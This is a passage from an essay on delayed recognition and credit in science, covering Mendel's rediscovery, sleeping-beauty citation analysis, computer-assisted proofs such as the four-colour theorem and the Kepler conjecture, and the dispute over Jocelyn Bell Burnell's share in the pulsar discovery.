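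Carl Correns, a German botanist who had been crossing maize and peas, received a copy of de Vries's paper on 21 April and had finished a reply by the following evening, with "G. Mendel's law" in the title. He wrote that he too had thought his result was new, until he found that Mendel had reached it and explained it in the same way. He added that Mendel had called the traits dominant and recessive and that, "by a strange coincidence", de Vries now used the same terms. In Austria, Erich Tschermak, who had defended a dissertation on the subject in January, hurried his own results into print.

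De Vries did credit Mendel in a longer German paper, saying that he had learned of the work after completing most of his experiments. Historians have doubted this claim. He gave inconsistent accounts of where he found the reference, and according to another story, a colleague sent him the paper in 1900. Some suspect that he added Mendel's name to the proofs after seeing what Correns had written. The evidence for that is weak, and the German paper may have named Mendel from the start, since de Vries had prepared it before the French note.

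The three men also probably did not make the discovery independently. Olby reports that neither de Vries nor Tschermak arrived at the theory without Mendel's help, and that Correns had read the paper in 1896 and perhaps forgotten it. In 1899 de Vries had published a count of 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white maize seeds, a ratio of 2.9 to 1, and remarked only that the hybrids could reproduce the types of their two parents. Darwin had counted 88 normal snapdragons and 37 with abnormal flowers and found no rule in them. Without a reason to expect a simple ratio, neither man noticed one. The rediscovery, a famous example of multiple discovery, may owe a good deal to three people having read the same paper.

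### Obscurity and resistance

The simplest explanation for the delay is that hardly anyone saw the paper. Brannigan objected that the mailing list, newspaper reports and citations show that Mendel was not obscure. But Michael MacRoberts, quoted by Batisteti and colleagues, replied in 1985 that the same facts could support the opposite conclusion. A dozen citations show only that a few people had read some of the paper, and about 120 copies sent abroad is not a large circulation.

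MacRoberts has the stronger argument, but obscurity cannot explain the whole delay. Mendel sent Nägeli the paper and seeds, and patiently answered his questions. The paper was also no easier to find in 1900 than in 1881, when Focke's survey pointed every specialist to it.

In his 1961 article "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", the sociologist Bernard Barber suggested that discoveries also go unrecognised because scientists resist them. According to its subtitle, quoted in the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's letter *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), this resistance had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological resistance. In Mendel's case, the obvious candidate for a resistant scientist is Nägeli, who believed that the parents' characters blend in their offspring, and who was a professor judging the work of a provincial schoolteacher. In 1902 a former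 secretary of the Brünn society recalled that people there had known Mendel's work but ignored it because Darwin's ideas were so dominant.

That memory was almost forty years old, and Nägeli's letters are not clear evidence of prejudice. He asked for more experiments, which is a normal response to a surprising result in one species, and Mendel told him that he would have been equally cautious. Scientists who resist a discovery also usually attack it in print, and the known citations from before 1900 contain no attack on Mendel. Later, the biometricians in England, who studied heredity by measuring small differences across whole populations, did attack his work, and their long fight with his supporters made it better known.

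### Prematurity

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent (1972) defined a discovery as premature when no short chain of simple reasoning connects its implications to what scientists already accept. He wanted "premature" to mean more than "ignored". His example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA is the hereditary material, which had little impact at first.

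Mendel's paper appears to fit this definition. He told Nägeli that he knew his results were "not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge". Biologists had not yet described how chromosomes carry hereditary material, so they knew of nothing in the cell that behaved as his theory required. By 1900 they knew much more about the cell nucleus, and Correns could update Mendel's explanation by replacing a few words.

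But several of the necessary steps were already available. English growers had reported in the 1820s that crossed peas showed one parent's colour or the other's, with nothing in between. Johann Dzierzon, a priest and beekeeper in nearby Silesia, had found that hybrid queen bees produced two kinds of drone in equal numbers. Schmalhausen followed Mendel's argument in 1874 without knowing about chromosomes. William Bateson, the English zoologist who did most to promote Mendel's work after 1900, spent years rejecting the theory that chromosomes carry heredity. Knowing about chromosomes may have made Mendel's work easier to believe, but people could evidently understand and even promote it without relying on that knowledge.

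### A paper about hybrids

In 1979 Brannigan and the historian Robert Olby each argued that Mendel's paper was about hybrids and addressed the old question of whether crossing two species can produce a new one. Both concluded that his contemporaries had not overlooked the founding paper of genetics, because he had not written it as one.

Much of the text supports them. Mendel did not mention heredity in his title, and he spent the last pages on other botanists' attempts to turn one species into another by repeated crossing, a section that many modern reprints leave out. He thought it particularly important that some hybrids breed true, because these "attain the status of new species". He even seems to have been too eager to believe in such hybrids. Olby notes that Mendel cited the botanist Carl von Gärtner for examples without mentioning Gärtner's doubts that they could last.

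Mendel's notation and his account of germ cells also show that he cannot have been thinking of a fixed pair of genes. A geneticist writes the offspring of a hybrid as AA + 2Aa + aa, because each plant carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Mendel wrote A + 2Aa + a, and said that only differing elements separate when germ cells form. Olby points out that if like elements stayed together, their number would increase with every fertilisation.

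Other historians dispute this account of Mendel's aims. *Gregor Mendel and the theory of species multiplication* argues that Olby assumed Mendel used an unusually strict definition of species, which would make his pea varieties separate species. If Mendel thought of them as varieties, his crosses have less bearing on where species come from. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* reproduces an 1861 newspaper report that described Mendel's experiments as an effort to improve vegetables and flowers. His motives may well have been mixed, but the argument from the notation does not depend on them.

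Brannigan overstates his case when he says that Mendel attracted little notice because "his identity with his contemporaries was so complete". Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, goes further and says that Mendel's paper announced no major findings. But Brannigan concedes that Mendel was the first both to establish the ratios and to explain them by the separation of elements in the germ cells, which is a major finding whatever Mendel wanted it for.

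Brannigan also argues that when Correns credited the law to Mendel in the title of his 1900 paper, he settled a priority contest and, in the process, turned Mendel into the founder of a science. De Vries had published first, but if the law was Mendel's, neither he nor Correns could claim priority. Olby agrees that honouring a dead predecessor was a convenient way to avoid conflict. This explanation of why the law was named after Mendel is convincing, because Correns wrote his paper in a day, in direct response to a rival, and included a barely disguised accusation of copying.

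It does not explain why other biologists began to use the work. Bateson had no claim of his own to protect. In July 1899, before he had read Mendel, he told an audience that the offspring of crosses "should then be examined statistically", one trait at a time. He thought evolution proceeded by jumps, not gradually as the biometricians believed, and Mendel's sharply separated traits looked like the evidence he needed. He soon had the paper translated. De Vries had confirmed the ratios in many species but thought them unimportant. He told Bateson in 1901 that Mendelism was an exception to the general rule of crossing, and later refused to sign a petition for a memorial to Mendel.

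The statistician Ronald Fisher wrote in 1936 that "each generation, perhaps, found in Mendel's paper only what it expected to find". He also argued that Mendel's counts were too close to the predicted ratios to have arisen by chance. This charge has troubled Mendel's admirers more than it has affected genetics, because many other people had done the same crosses by 1936.

The evidence supports a change in the question biologists were asking better than any other single explanation. Specialists in the 1870s wanted to know whether hybrids reverted or bred true, and Mendel's results with peas matched an answer they already knew. By 1900 biologists were arguing about how variations pass from parent to offspring, and some already used counts to study this. The paper's obscurity also made it less likely that someone with the later question would find it early.

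### Sleeping beauties

In citation research, a "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. Earlier researchers had chosen a minimum length of sleep and number of later citations, so their results depended on those cutoffs. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient *B*.

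To calculate it, draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line, and divide the gap by the larger of 1 and that year's citations. Then add up the results:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in year *t*, and *c*ₜ is the number of citations. Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 10 citations in successive years.

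| Year | Citations | Height of line | Gap | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The score is 18. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations has the same peak and more citations overall, but it stays on the line every year and scores 0. Dividing by the year's citations makes early citations lower the score further. If the first paper had received 4 citations instead of 1 in year 4, that year would have added 1 to its score instead of 7.

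A 1906 paper on adsorption by the chemist Herbert Freundlich had the highest score, 11,600, and its citations rose sharply in 2002. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen is fourteenth on the list, with an awakening in 1994, which shows that fame did not guarantee early attention. Ke and colleagues found that scores vary continuously, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

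That seems to conflict with *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019), which used fixed limits and found that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Both can be right, because the number of sleeping beauties on a continuous scale depends on the cutoff. The one in a thousand figure suggests that being ignored is weak evidence of being ahead of one's time.

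Citations are also an imperfect measure of acceptance. The paper that introduced Fisher's exact test has a high beauty coefficient, but statisticians had used the test as a standard method for decades, often without citing the paper. In such cases a community accepts a result long before it formally credits the source. Mendel's paper is not in the data, which begin in 1900, but one of the findings fits his case well. For about 80 per cent of the top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, and the people who rediscovered these papers were often working on a different problem from the author's.

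### Wegener and open rejection

A result can also be famous and still be rejected. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, and to similar rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Geologists debated the idea at length, including at a symposium in New York in 1926, and most rejected it. They did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor showed new crust spreading from underwater ridges.

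Obscurity does not explain this delay. Resistance to an outsider probably contributed, but the critics also had a good argument, because the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents. Scientists could easily connect his fossils to accepted knowledge but not his claim that continents move, so his theory fits Stent's definition of prematurity better than Mendel's does.

### Results produced by machines

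Stent's definition of prematurity does not depend on who made the discovery, so an AI system's result could be premature too. Mendel could offer Nägeli only seeds and arguments, whereas formal verification can settle whether a theorem is true. But a verified proof that nobody understands still lacks the simple logical steps that Stent thought must connect a discovery to accepted knowledge.

Discoveries made by AI could also be overlooked. A large AI company gets noticed more easily than a provincial monk, but if its system produces thousands of results, most may go unread. Scientists would still resist some results because of their content, and some would distrust a result simply because a machine had produced it. Resistance from personal rivalry or snobbery about rank needs a human target, which could be the people who ran the system or the company that built it.

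Brannigan and Olby's argument about 1900 applies to AI more easily than their argument about Mendel's purpose, since it is unclear whether a program has a purpose beyond the task somebody gave it. Later researchers can decide that a machine's result was the discovery of something nobody had asked for, and rivals may find it convenient to give the machine the credit. Mendel suited that role because he had been dead for 16 years and could not compete with anyone for a post or a prize. An AI system would not compete for them either, but the company that owns it might gain a great deal from the credit, which would make the system a less neutral choice than Mendel.

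## Proofs by computer, from the four-colour theorem to the Kepler conjecture

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. No person could check all the computer's work by hand, so mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof that nobody had read in full. They faced the same problem on a larger scale in 1998, with a proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking balls.

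### How the four-colour proof works

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

The proof starts by assuming that the four-colour theorem is false. Some maps then need five colours, and one of these has the fewest countries. Mathematicians call it a minimal counterexample, and they try to show that it cannot exist. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map that needs at most four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a fourth for the country when it is put back, so the original map would not need five. A country with three neighbours is therefore "reducible",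 meaning that it cannot appear in a minimal counterexample. Clusters of countries can be reducible too.

In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Countries with two, three, four and five neighbours therefore form an "unavoidable" list, meaning that every map contains at least one of them. If everything on an unavoidable list is reducible, the four-colour theorem follows. Kempe thought he had shown that everything on his list was reducible, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found that Kempe's argument failed for countries with five neighbours.

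Later mathematicians tried to replace the five-sided country with larger clusters. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a way to find unavoidable lists. He gave each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*, so that a pentagon has +1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each point, where the charges add up to 12. He then moved charge from the pentagons to their neighbours according to fixed rules. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. The clusters that can occur around such a country make up an unavoidable list.

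To show that a cluster is reducible, one tries every colouring of the ring of countries around it. One cluster of four pentagons has a ring of six countries, with 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of these extend directly to the pentagons, and the other 15 do after some colours are swapped elsewhere on the map. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder clusters would take a person about five years of full-time work, according to Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

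Appel and Haken therefore used the computer for the reducibility tests and built the final unavoidable list by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods. They circulated a version with 1,936 configurations in July 1976 and cut it to 1,482 for publication in 1977. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) contrasts this with later uses of AI, because the program only verified cases that earlier steps of the proof had identified. That describes the published proof fairly, but during the search Appel and Haken had also used another program to look for promising lists, and they recalled that its strategies were often "far more clever than those we would have tried".

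### The race to finish

Appel and Haken did not name either program as an author. They alone signed the first part of the published proof, and John Koch, a graduate student who had worked on the reducibility programs, joined them as an author on the second. People usually call it the Appel–Haken proof.

Several others nearly proved the theorem first. Frank Allaire, at the University of Waterloo, had better methods for testing reducibility and expected to finish within months. Appel and Haken knew about his methods and guessed that waiting was risky, so they recruited their children to help with the final check. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the remaining repairs took five days. Haken was reassured because they could always replace a faulty configuration with others.

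The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* then sent the reducibility part to Allaire to referee. He was bitterly disappointed at losing the race, but Wilson reports that he did the job conscientiously. Heesch was distressed too. He had worked on the problem for forty years, and the method was essentially his.

### The objections

Haken presented the proof to a packed hall in Toronto in August 1976. One listener expected a great ovation but heard only polite applause. Many mathematicians there were uneasy about the use of a computer, and some seemed to hope that the printouts contained an error.

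Others objected that the proof explained nothing. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that it made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". A reader could see that an unavoidable list of reducible configurations existed, but not why. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

The head of one mathematics department would not let the two men meet his graduate students. He argued that first-rate mathematicians would no longer look for a decent proof, because they could not be the first to prove the theorem. His reaction was extreme, but he had noticed a real problem with the priority rule, which leaves little reward for someone who later finds a better proof.

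In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check every step. Nobody could do this for the reducibility tests. Mathematicians believed the results because they had evidence that the computer and its programs were reliable, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that if the four-colour theorem really was a theorem, mathematics had become partly experimental.

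Other philosophers replied that mathematics had always been partly experimental in this sense. A mathematician who does a long calculation on paper also relies on evidence, such as having checked it twice and seldom making mistakes. Ted Swart, a former chemist who had been working on the problem with Allaire, added that computers, unlike people, do not get tired. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the philosophers in this debate came to use Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that it dissolves some of the supposed problems. The two do seem to differ, because a new result from a repeated calculation means that a person or machine has made a mistake, whereas a new result from a repeated experiment may mean that the world has changed.

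Tymoczko was right about why people believed the result, though his critics were right that the proof differed from earlier ones only in degree, even if the difference was very large. Both sides concentrated on the computer, but specialists later worried most about the part Appel and Haken had done by hand.

### The later proofs

In the early 1980s a rumour spread that the proof contained a serious error. It probably began with a mistake that a German engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, had found and that Haken took two weeks to correct. Nobody has found a significant error since.

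Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They were most concerned about the 487 rules, because nobody had independently checked the entire hand analysis. They decided it would be more fun to find their own proof by the same general method. This took them a year, and their proof needed only 633 configurations and 32 rules. They used a computer for both halves, because they trusted it more than people for such long arguments.

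A 1997 article on the four-colour theorem by Robertson, Sanders and colleagues has no written proofs for two of its lemmas (intermediate results). As they explain in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014), they simply asserted that they had verified these by computer. But they also released the programs, which anyone could run at home in a few hours.

The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining need for trust. By September 2004 he had written out their proof, including the computations, in about 60,000 lines for Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. He explained in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that a sceptic needs to read only about 200 of those lines, which define terms such as "map" and the real numbers. The sceptic still has to trust Coq and the computer running it, but many people use both for other purposes and would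 be likely to notice faults.

Mathematicians disagree on when doubts about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem ended. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) dates this to 2005 and credits Gonthier. Gonthier himself thought the 1990s proof and a corrected edition of the original had already cleared up most of the doubts.

### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

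In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent.

The claim is hard to prove because a packing contains infinitely many balls. In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed studying one ball and its neighbours instead, and he later suggested using computers. The obvious method, which gives each ball all the space closer to its centre than to any other, does not work. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), explains that if twelve balls touch a central one at the corners of an imaginary twenty-sided solid, the central ball fills about 75.5 per cent of its share. That is more than Kepler's limit, although nobody can continue the pattern through all of space. A successful method needs a more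 complicated division, in which balls in crowded places take some of the empty space near their neighbours.

Thomas Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. They divided space into regions and used a computer to list every pattern of neighbouring balls that a counterexample could contain. Other programs then ruled out the patterns one by one. The written part was about 250 pages, and the programs and data took up three gigabytes.

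Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, assigned twelve referees, when most journals use one to three. The referees had reason to be careful. Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a supposed proof in 1993, and most mathematicians came to think it was wrong, partly because Hales had found counterexamples to some of its claims. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led the referees, who ran seminars on Hales's proof for whole academic years. They could not inspect all the code, so they tested its consistency and studied the reasoning behind it.

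Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, reports that in July 2002 the referees said they had found no errors and were 99 per cent certain the proof was sound. But MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify it and never would, because "they have run out of energy". He also hinted that a clearer manuscript might have helped. Hales and Ferguson had declined to spend another year rewriting theirs.

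The refereeing was strong evidence for Tymoczko's argument. Referees of a proof are supposed to say whether it is right, not give a degree of confidence as experimenters often do. These referees had also checked only a sample and inferred that the rest was probably sound, much as factory inspectors do.

The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and another journal published the full version in 2006. When the shortened version appeared, the *Annals* editors announced a policy on computer-assisted proofs. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they would look at how the authors had guarded against mistakes.

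Hales usually gets most of the credit for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Szpiro calls it Hales's proof and says Ferguson assisted, while Lagarias's book calls it the Hales–Ferguson proof. Hales himself credits Ferguson with proving the last of the inequalities they needed in 1998.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to verify the whole proof formally. He recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that he started it out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees".

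The project finished in 2014, after about 20 years of combined work by people in Pittsburgh, Munich, Hanoi and elsewhere. The proof has about half a million lines of code, and its slowest part took 5,000 hours of processor time. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the official account, has 22 authors. Hales singled out Alexey Solovyev for "enormous credit" because he had done all the formal work on the inequalities that took most of the computing time.

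The team made the formal statement as simple as they could, so that people could compare it with Kepler's claim. Take any packing of balls of radius 1. The team proved that there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

centres of balls. Each ball has 1/*r*³ of the sphere's volume, so multiplying by 1/*r*³ turns this into a density of at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As the sphere grows, *c*/*r* shrinks towards zero and Kepler's limit remains.

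Formalisation also exposed errors that the referees had missed. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious gap, for which they published a repair in 2010. None of these invalidated the proof, so the referees' confidence was justified, but their failure to find errors had been weaker evidence of the proof's correctness than it sounded.

Hales and colleagues noted that they had verified a rewritten proof, not the 1998 original. The new version used a better way of dividing space, which Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and replaced all the old inequalities. The verification still required some trust in people, because the team used two proof checkers and Hales had translated a statement from one to the other by hand, a step he called "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

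### A proof that the program found

People planned the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and computers worked through the individual cases. But for the Robbins conjecture, the program itself found the argument.

The conjecture is about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed describing it with one short equation, together with the usual rules that order and grouping do not matter when things are joined by "or":

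*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Here + means "or" and *n* means "not". Ordinary logic satisfies this equation because the two inner parts, "neither *x* nor *y*" and "*y* but not *x*", cover every case in which *x* is false, so denying both leaves *x*. The open question was whether every system that satisfies the equation must be Boolean. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on it without success and gave it to students and visitors.

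William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, gave the Robbins conjecture to his program EQP on 2 October 1996. EQP produced a proof eight days later, according to a New York Times report quoted in the online post *breakthrough in AI*. Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, calls this the first time a computer found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove.

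The proof of the Robbins problem was short enough for a person to check. It was not easy to follow, because some steps substitute long expressions that nobody would think of trying, but McCune published simpler versions the next year. The proof did not set off a dispute like the one over the four-colour theorem, although the program contributed far more of the reasoning. This suggests that mathematicians in 1976 were troubled less by the use of a computer than by being unable to check its work. The comparison is imperfect because the Robbins problem was less famous and lay on the border between mathematics and logic.

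People credit the proof in different ways. McCune (1996) wrote on his web page, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, that EQP had proved the theorem automatically. *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, a page in the TPTP library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, credits McCune "using EQP" and adds that he built on work by Steve Winker. In the early 1980s Winker had proved that it was enough to find two elements, *C* and *D*, for which *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*), and EQP's proof relied on this result.

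In a statement reprinted by Mathesis Universalis (1997), McCune explained that he had run the search many times, studying the output and adjusting the search between runs. He called the solution automatic because he had not known the answer. Both descriptions of the credit are therefore defensible, since EQP found the derivation, but McCune wrote EQP and guided its work on a problem that Winker had already made easier.

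### Shalosh B. Ekhad

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, of Rutgers University, credits his computer as an author. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, after the Hebrew for "three" and "one", because his first machine was an AT&T 3B1. One of his programs prints short proofs as papers with Ekhad's name at the top.

Other people have also treated Zeilberger's computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, as an author. *Doron Zeilberger's Articles* lists a 2020 paper in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* by Ekhad, Zeilberger and Wadim Zudilin. The computer science index dblp has a page titled *Shalosh B. Ekhad*, which gives the computer's affiliation as the Rutgers mathematics department and includes a note not to confuse it with Zeilberger.

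A byline can therefore include a machine without causing much trouble, at least when everybody knows who is responsible for the work. Ekhad's bylines are weaker evidence that mathematicians think the machine has earned the credit, because Zeilberger decides when Ekhad is an author, and the name has outlasted the computer it came from.

### Thurston's argument

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston argued that the real aim of mathematicians is to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, rather than to prove theorems. He compared a theorem without understanding to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which beginners in computing sometimes make and then find they did not really want.

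Thurston was also defending himself, which readers often forget, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and cited some of Thurston's work as an example, complaining that he had never fully published the proof of a great insight.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a dense, conventional style. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, though many good questions remained. Thurston blamed the difficulty of his papers and the lack of credit left for anyone else. In his next subject he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and tried to explain how he thought. He concluded that rewarding people mainly for theorems slows mathematics down.

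Jaffe and Quinn answered in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston was extraordinarily gifted and should not assume that informal understanding would be enough for others. Both sides cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston noted that experts had believed it because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. A gap was then found in the details, and Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair it. The experts had judged the ideas well, but their judgement had not been enough to establish the proof.

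Thurston also thought the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof. He believed people accepted that it was correct but still wanted to understand it. This was true of Stewart, but not of everyone. Some of the audience in Toronto hoped for an error, and Robertson and his colleagues wrote a new proof partly because they thought people had not fully accepted the old one.

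Those doubts faded because other people could run the programs, and later because Coq had checked every step, not because mathematicians had come to understand the theorem fully. Robin Thomas, who helped to write the simpler proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Every proof still depended on a computer and a long list of cases. The referees in the Kepler case also understood the strategy well enough to be 99 per cent certain, but it took formal verification to remove the remaining doubt.

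Mathematicians also got used to computers. In 1976 many distrusted the part of the proof that a machine had done, but by the 1990s Robertson's team distrusted the work done by hand. This change is hard to separate from the effect of better checking, since each successful check gave people another reason to trust the next one. The *Annals* had already accepted another computer-aided proof when Hales's referees gave up, so habit alone was not enough. Some mathematicians also never got used to such proofs. The mathematician Pierre Deligne told a reporter, "I believe in a proof if I understand it."

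Checking therefore best explains why mathematicians came to agree that the theorems are true. Thurston's argument better explains what makes a proof useful afterwards. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, using the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a result is true and fully explaining why.

But Thurston was too quick to separate formal proofs from understanding when he called them "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being. Bill Casselman, the graphics editor of an American Mathematical Society journal, observed in *About the Cover* (2008) that preparing a proof for a computer often forces people to make the original much clearer. For Flyspeck, for example, Hales rewrote his proof so thoroughly that it filled a new book, and one of the proof's central inequalities has since been used to solve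 two other open problems in geometry.

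## Nobel Prizes for pulsars and protein structures

In 1974 the Cambridge astronomer Antony Hewish shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in discovering pulsars, which his research student Jocelyn Bell had noticed first. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, although the predictions came from their program AlphaFold2. Scientists soon accepted both results and built on them, and the arguments were about whether the prizes had gone to the right people.

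### A bit of scruff

A pulsar is the small, dense remnant of an exploded star. It spins quickly and gives off radio waves that reach the Earth as regular pulses. Nobody at Cambridge was looking for one in 1967. Hewish wanted to find quasars, which are distant, compact sources of radio waves. He had realised that they would flicker as their waves passed through the gas streaming out from the Sun, so he designed a telescope to detect the flicker. Bell, now Jocelyn Bell Burnell, joined him as a doctoral student just before construction started.

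Bell Burnell (1979), in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, recalled that about five people, helped by some students on vacation, put up more than a thousand posts for the telescope on a site the size of 57 tennis courts. From July 1967 she alone ran the telescope and analysed its output, under Hewish's supervision. It produced 96 feet of chart paper a day, which she read by eye. The group had decided not to use a computer at first, partly because it was hard to program one to recognise different kinds of signal, as a person could.

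After six or eight weeks Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed "a bit of 'scruff'" that looked like neither a quasar nor interference, and remembered seeing it before in the same patch of sky. She and Hewish decided to record it on faster-moving paper, which would spread the signal out. For weeks she recorded nothing but noise. At the end of November she caught the signal, a series of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish's first reaction was that they must be man-made. She later thought this very sensible, and blamed ignorance for her own willingness to believe they came from a star.

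The group then tested the other explanations. Hewish established that the source kept time with the stars, which only other astronomers on Earth would do. Two colleagues detected the pulses with a second telescope, which ruled out a fault in the first, and John Pilkington showed that they came from outside the solar system but inside the galaxy. Hewish also checked whether the source was moving around a star, as a planet with a transmitter would, and found only the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell Burnell found a second source in a different part of the sky. The telescope worked badly in the cold, but she got it going for the five minutes she needed. Two sets of aliens were unlikely to be signalling to the same planet at the same time on the same improbable frequency, so a natural explanation now looked much more likely.

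Koertge's question about who discovered *that* something is so is useful here. Bell Burnell discovered that a recurring signal came from a fixed place in the sky, that it pulsed regularly and that there were others like it. Hewish and the others established that it was not a fault or a human transmission. Their February 1968 paper in *Nature* had five authors, with Hewish first and Bell second, so her colleagues did credit her.

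### The 1974 prize and Hoyle's protest

The physics prize went to Hewish and Martin Ryle, the head of the Cambridge group. The Academy honoured Ryle for his inventions in radio astronomy and Hewish for his "decisive role in the discovery of pulsars". Many scientists complained that Bell Burnell should have shared the prize, according to The Schools' Observatory's *Jocelyn Bell-Burnell*.

The most prominent critic was the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who in 1975 accused the Cambridge group of keeping the discovery quiet while senior people took it over. In a letter to *The Times*, he also argued that people underrated Bell Burnell's achievement because searching through records sounds simple. He said her achievement was to take seriously something that all past experience suggested was impossible. Hewish replied that she had been using his telescope to carry out a survey he had planned.

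Hoyle's charge of secrecy is weak. Bell Burnell called such comments "wide of the mark", and the group submitted its paper about two months after she first recorded the pulses, based on only three hours of observation. His other argument is much better, because Hewish's plan explains why a sensitive telescope was pointing at the sky, but not why anyone paid attention to a smudge that did not fit the plan. A less careful student could have completed the quasar survey without finding a pulsar.

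Bell Burnell disagreed with her defenders. In an after-dinner speech, first printed in 1977, she said that disputes over where a student's work ends and a supervisor's begins are always difficult and probably impossible to resolve. That is often true, but her own account of this case is unusually clear about who did what. She also said that a supervisor has final responsibility for a project and takes the blame if it fails, so it was only fair for him to benefit from its success. This is a good reason to reward Hewish, but it doesn't justify leaving her out, since the prize had only two winners and the rules allow three.

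Bell Burnell thought it would "demean Nobel Prizes" to give them to research students, except in very exceptional cases, and she did not think hers was one. The Academy later made such an exception for Russell Hulse, who was also a graduate student when he discovered a pulsar orbiting another star in 1974. He shared the 1993 physics prize with his supervisor, Joseph Taylor. Bell Burnell ended by saying that she was not upset and was in good company. Her modesty should be treated with some of the caution that Merton recommended for biographies, but she had nothing obvious to gain from defending Hewish.

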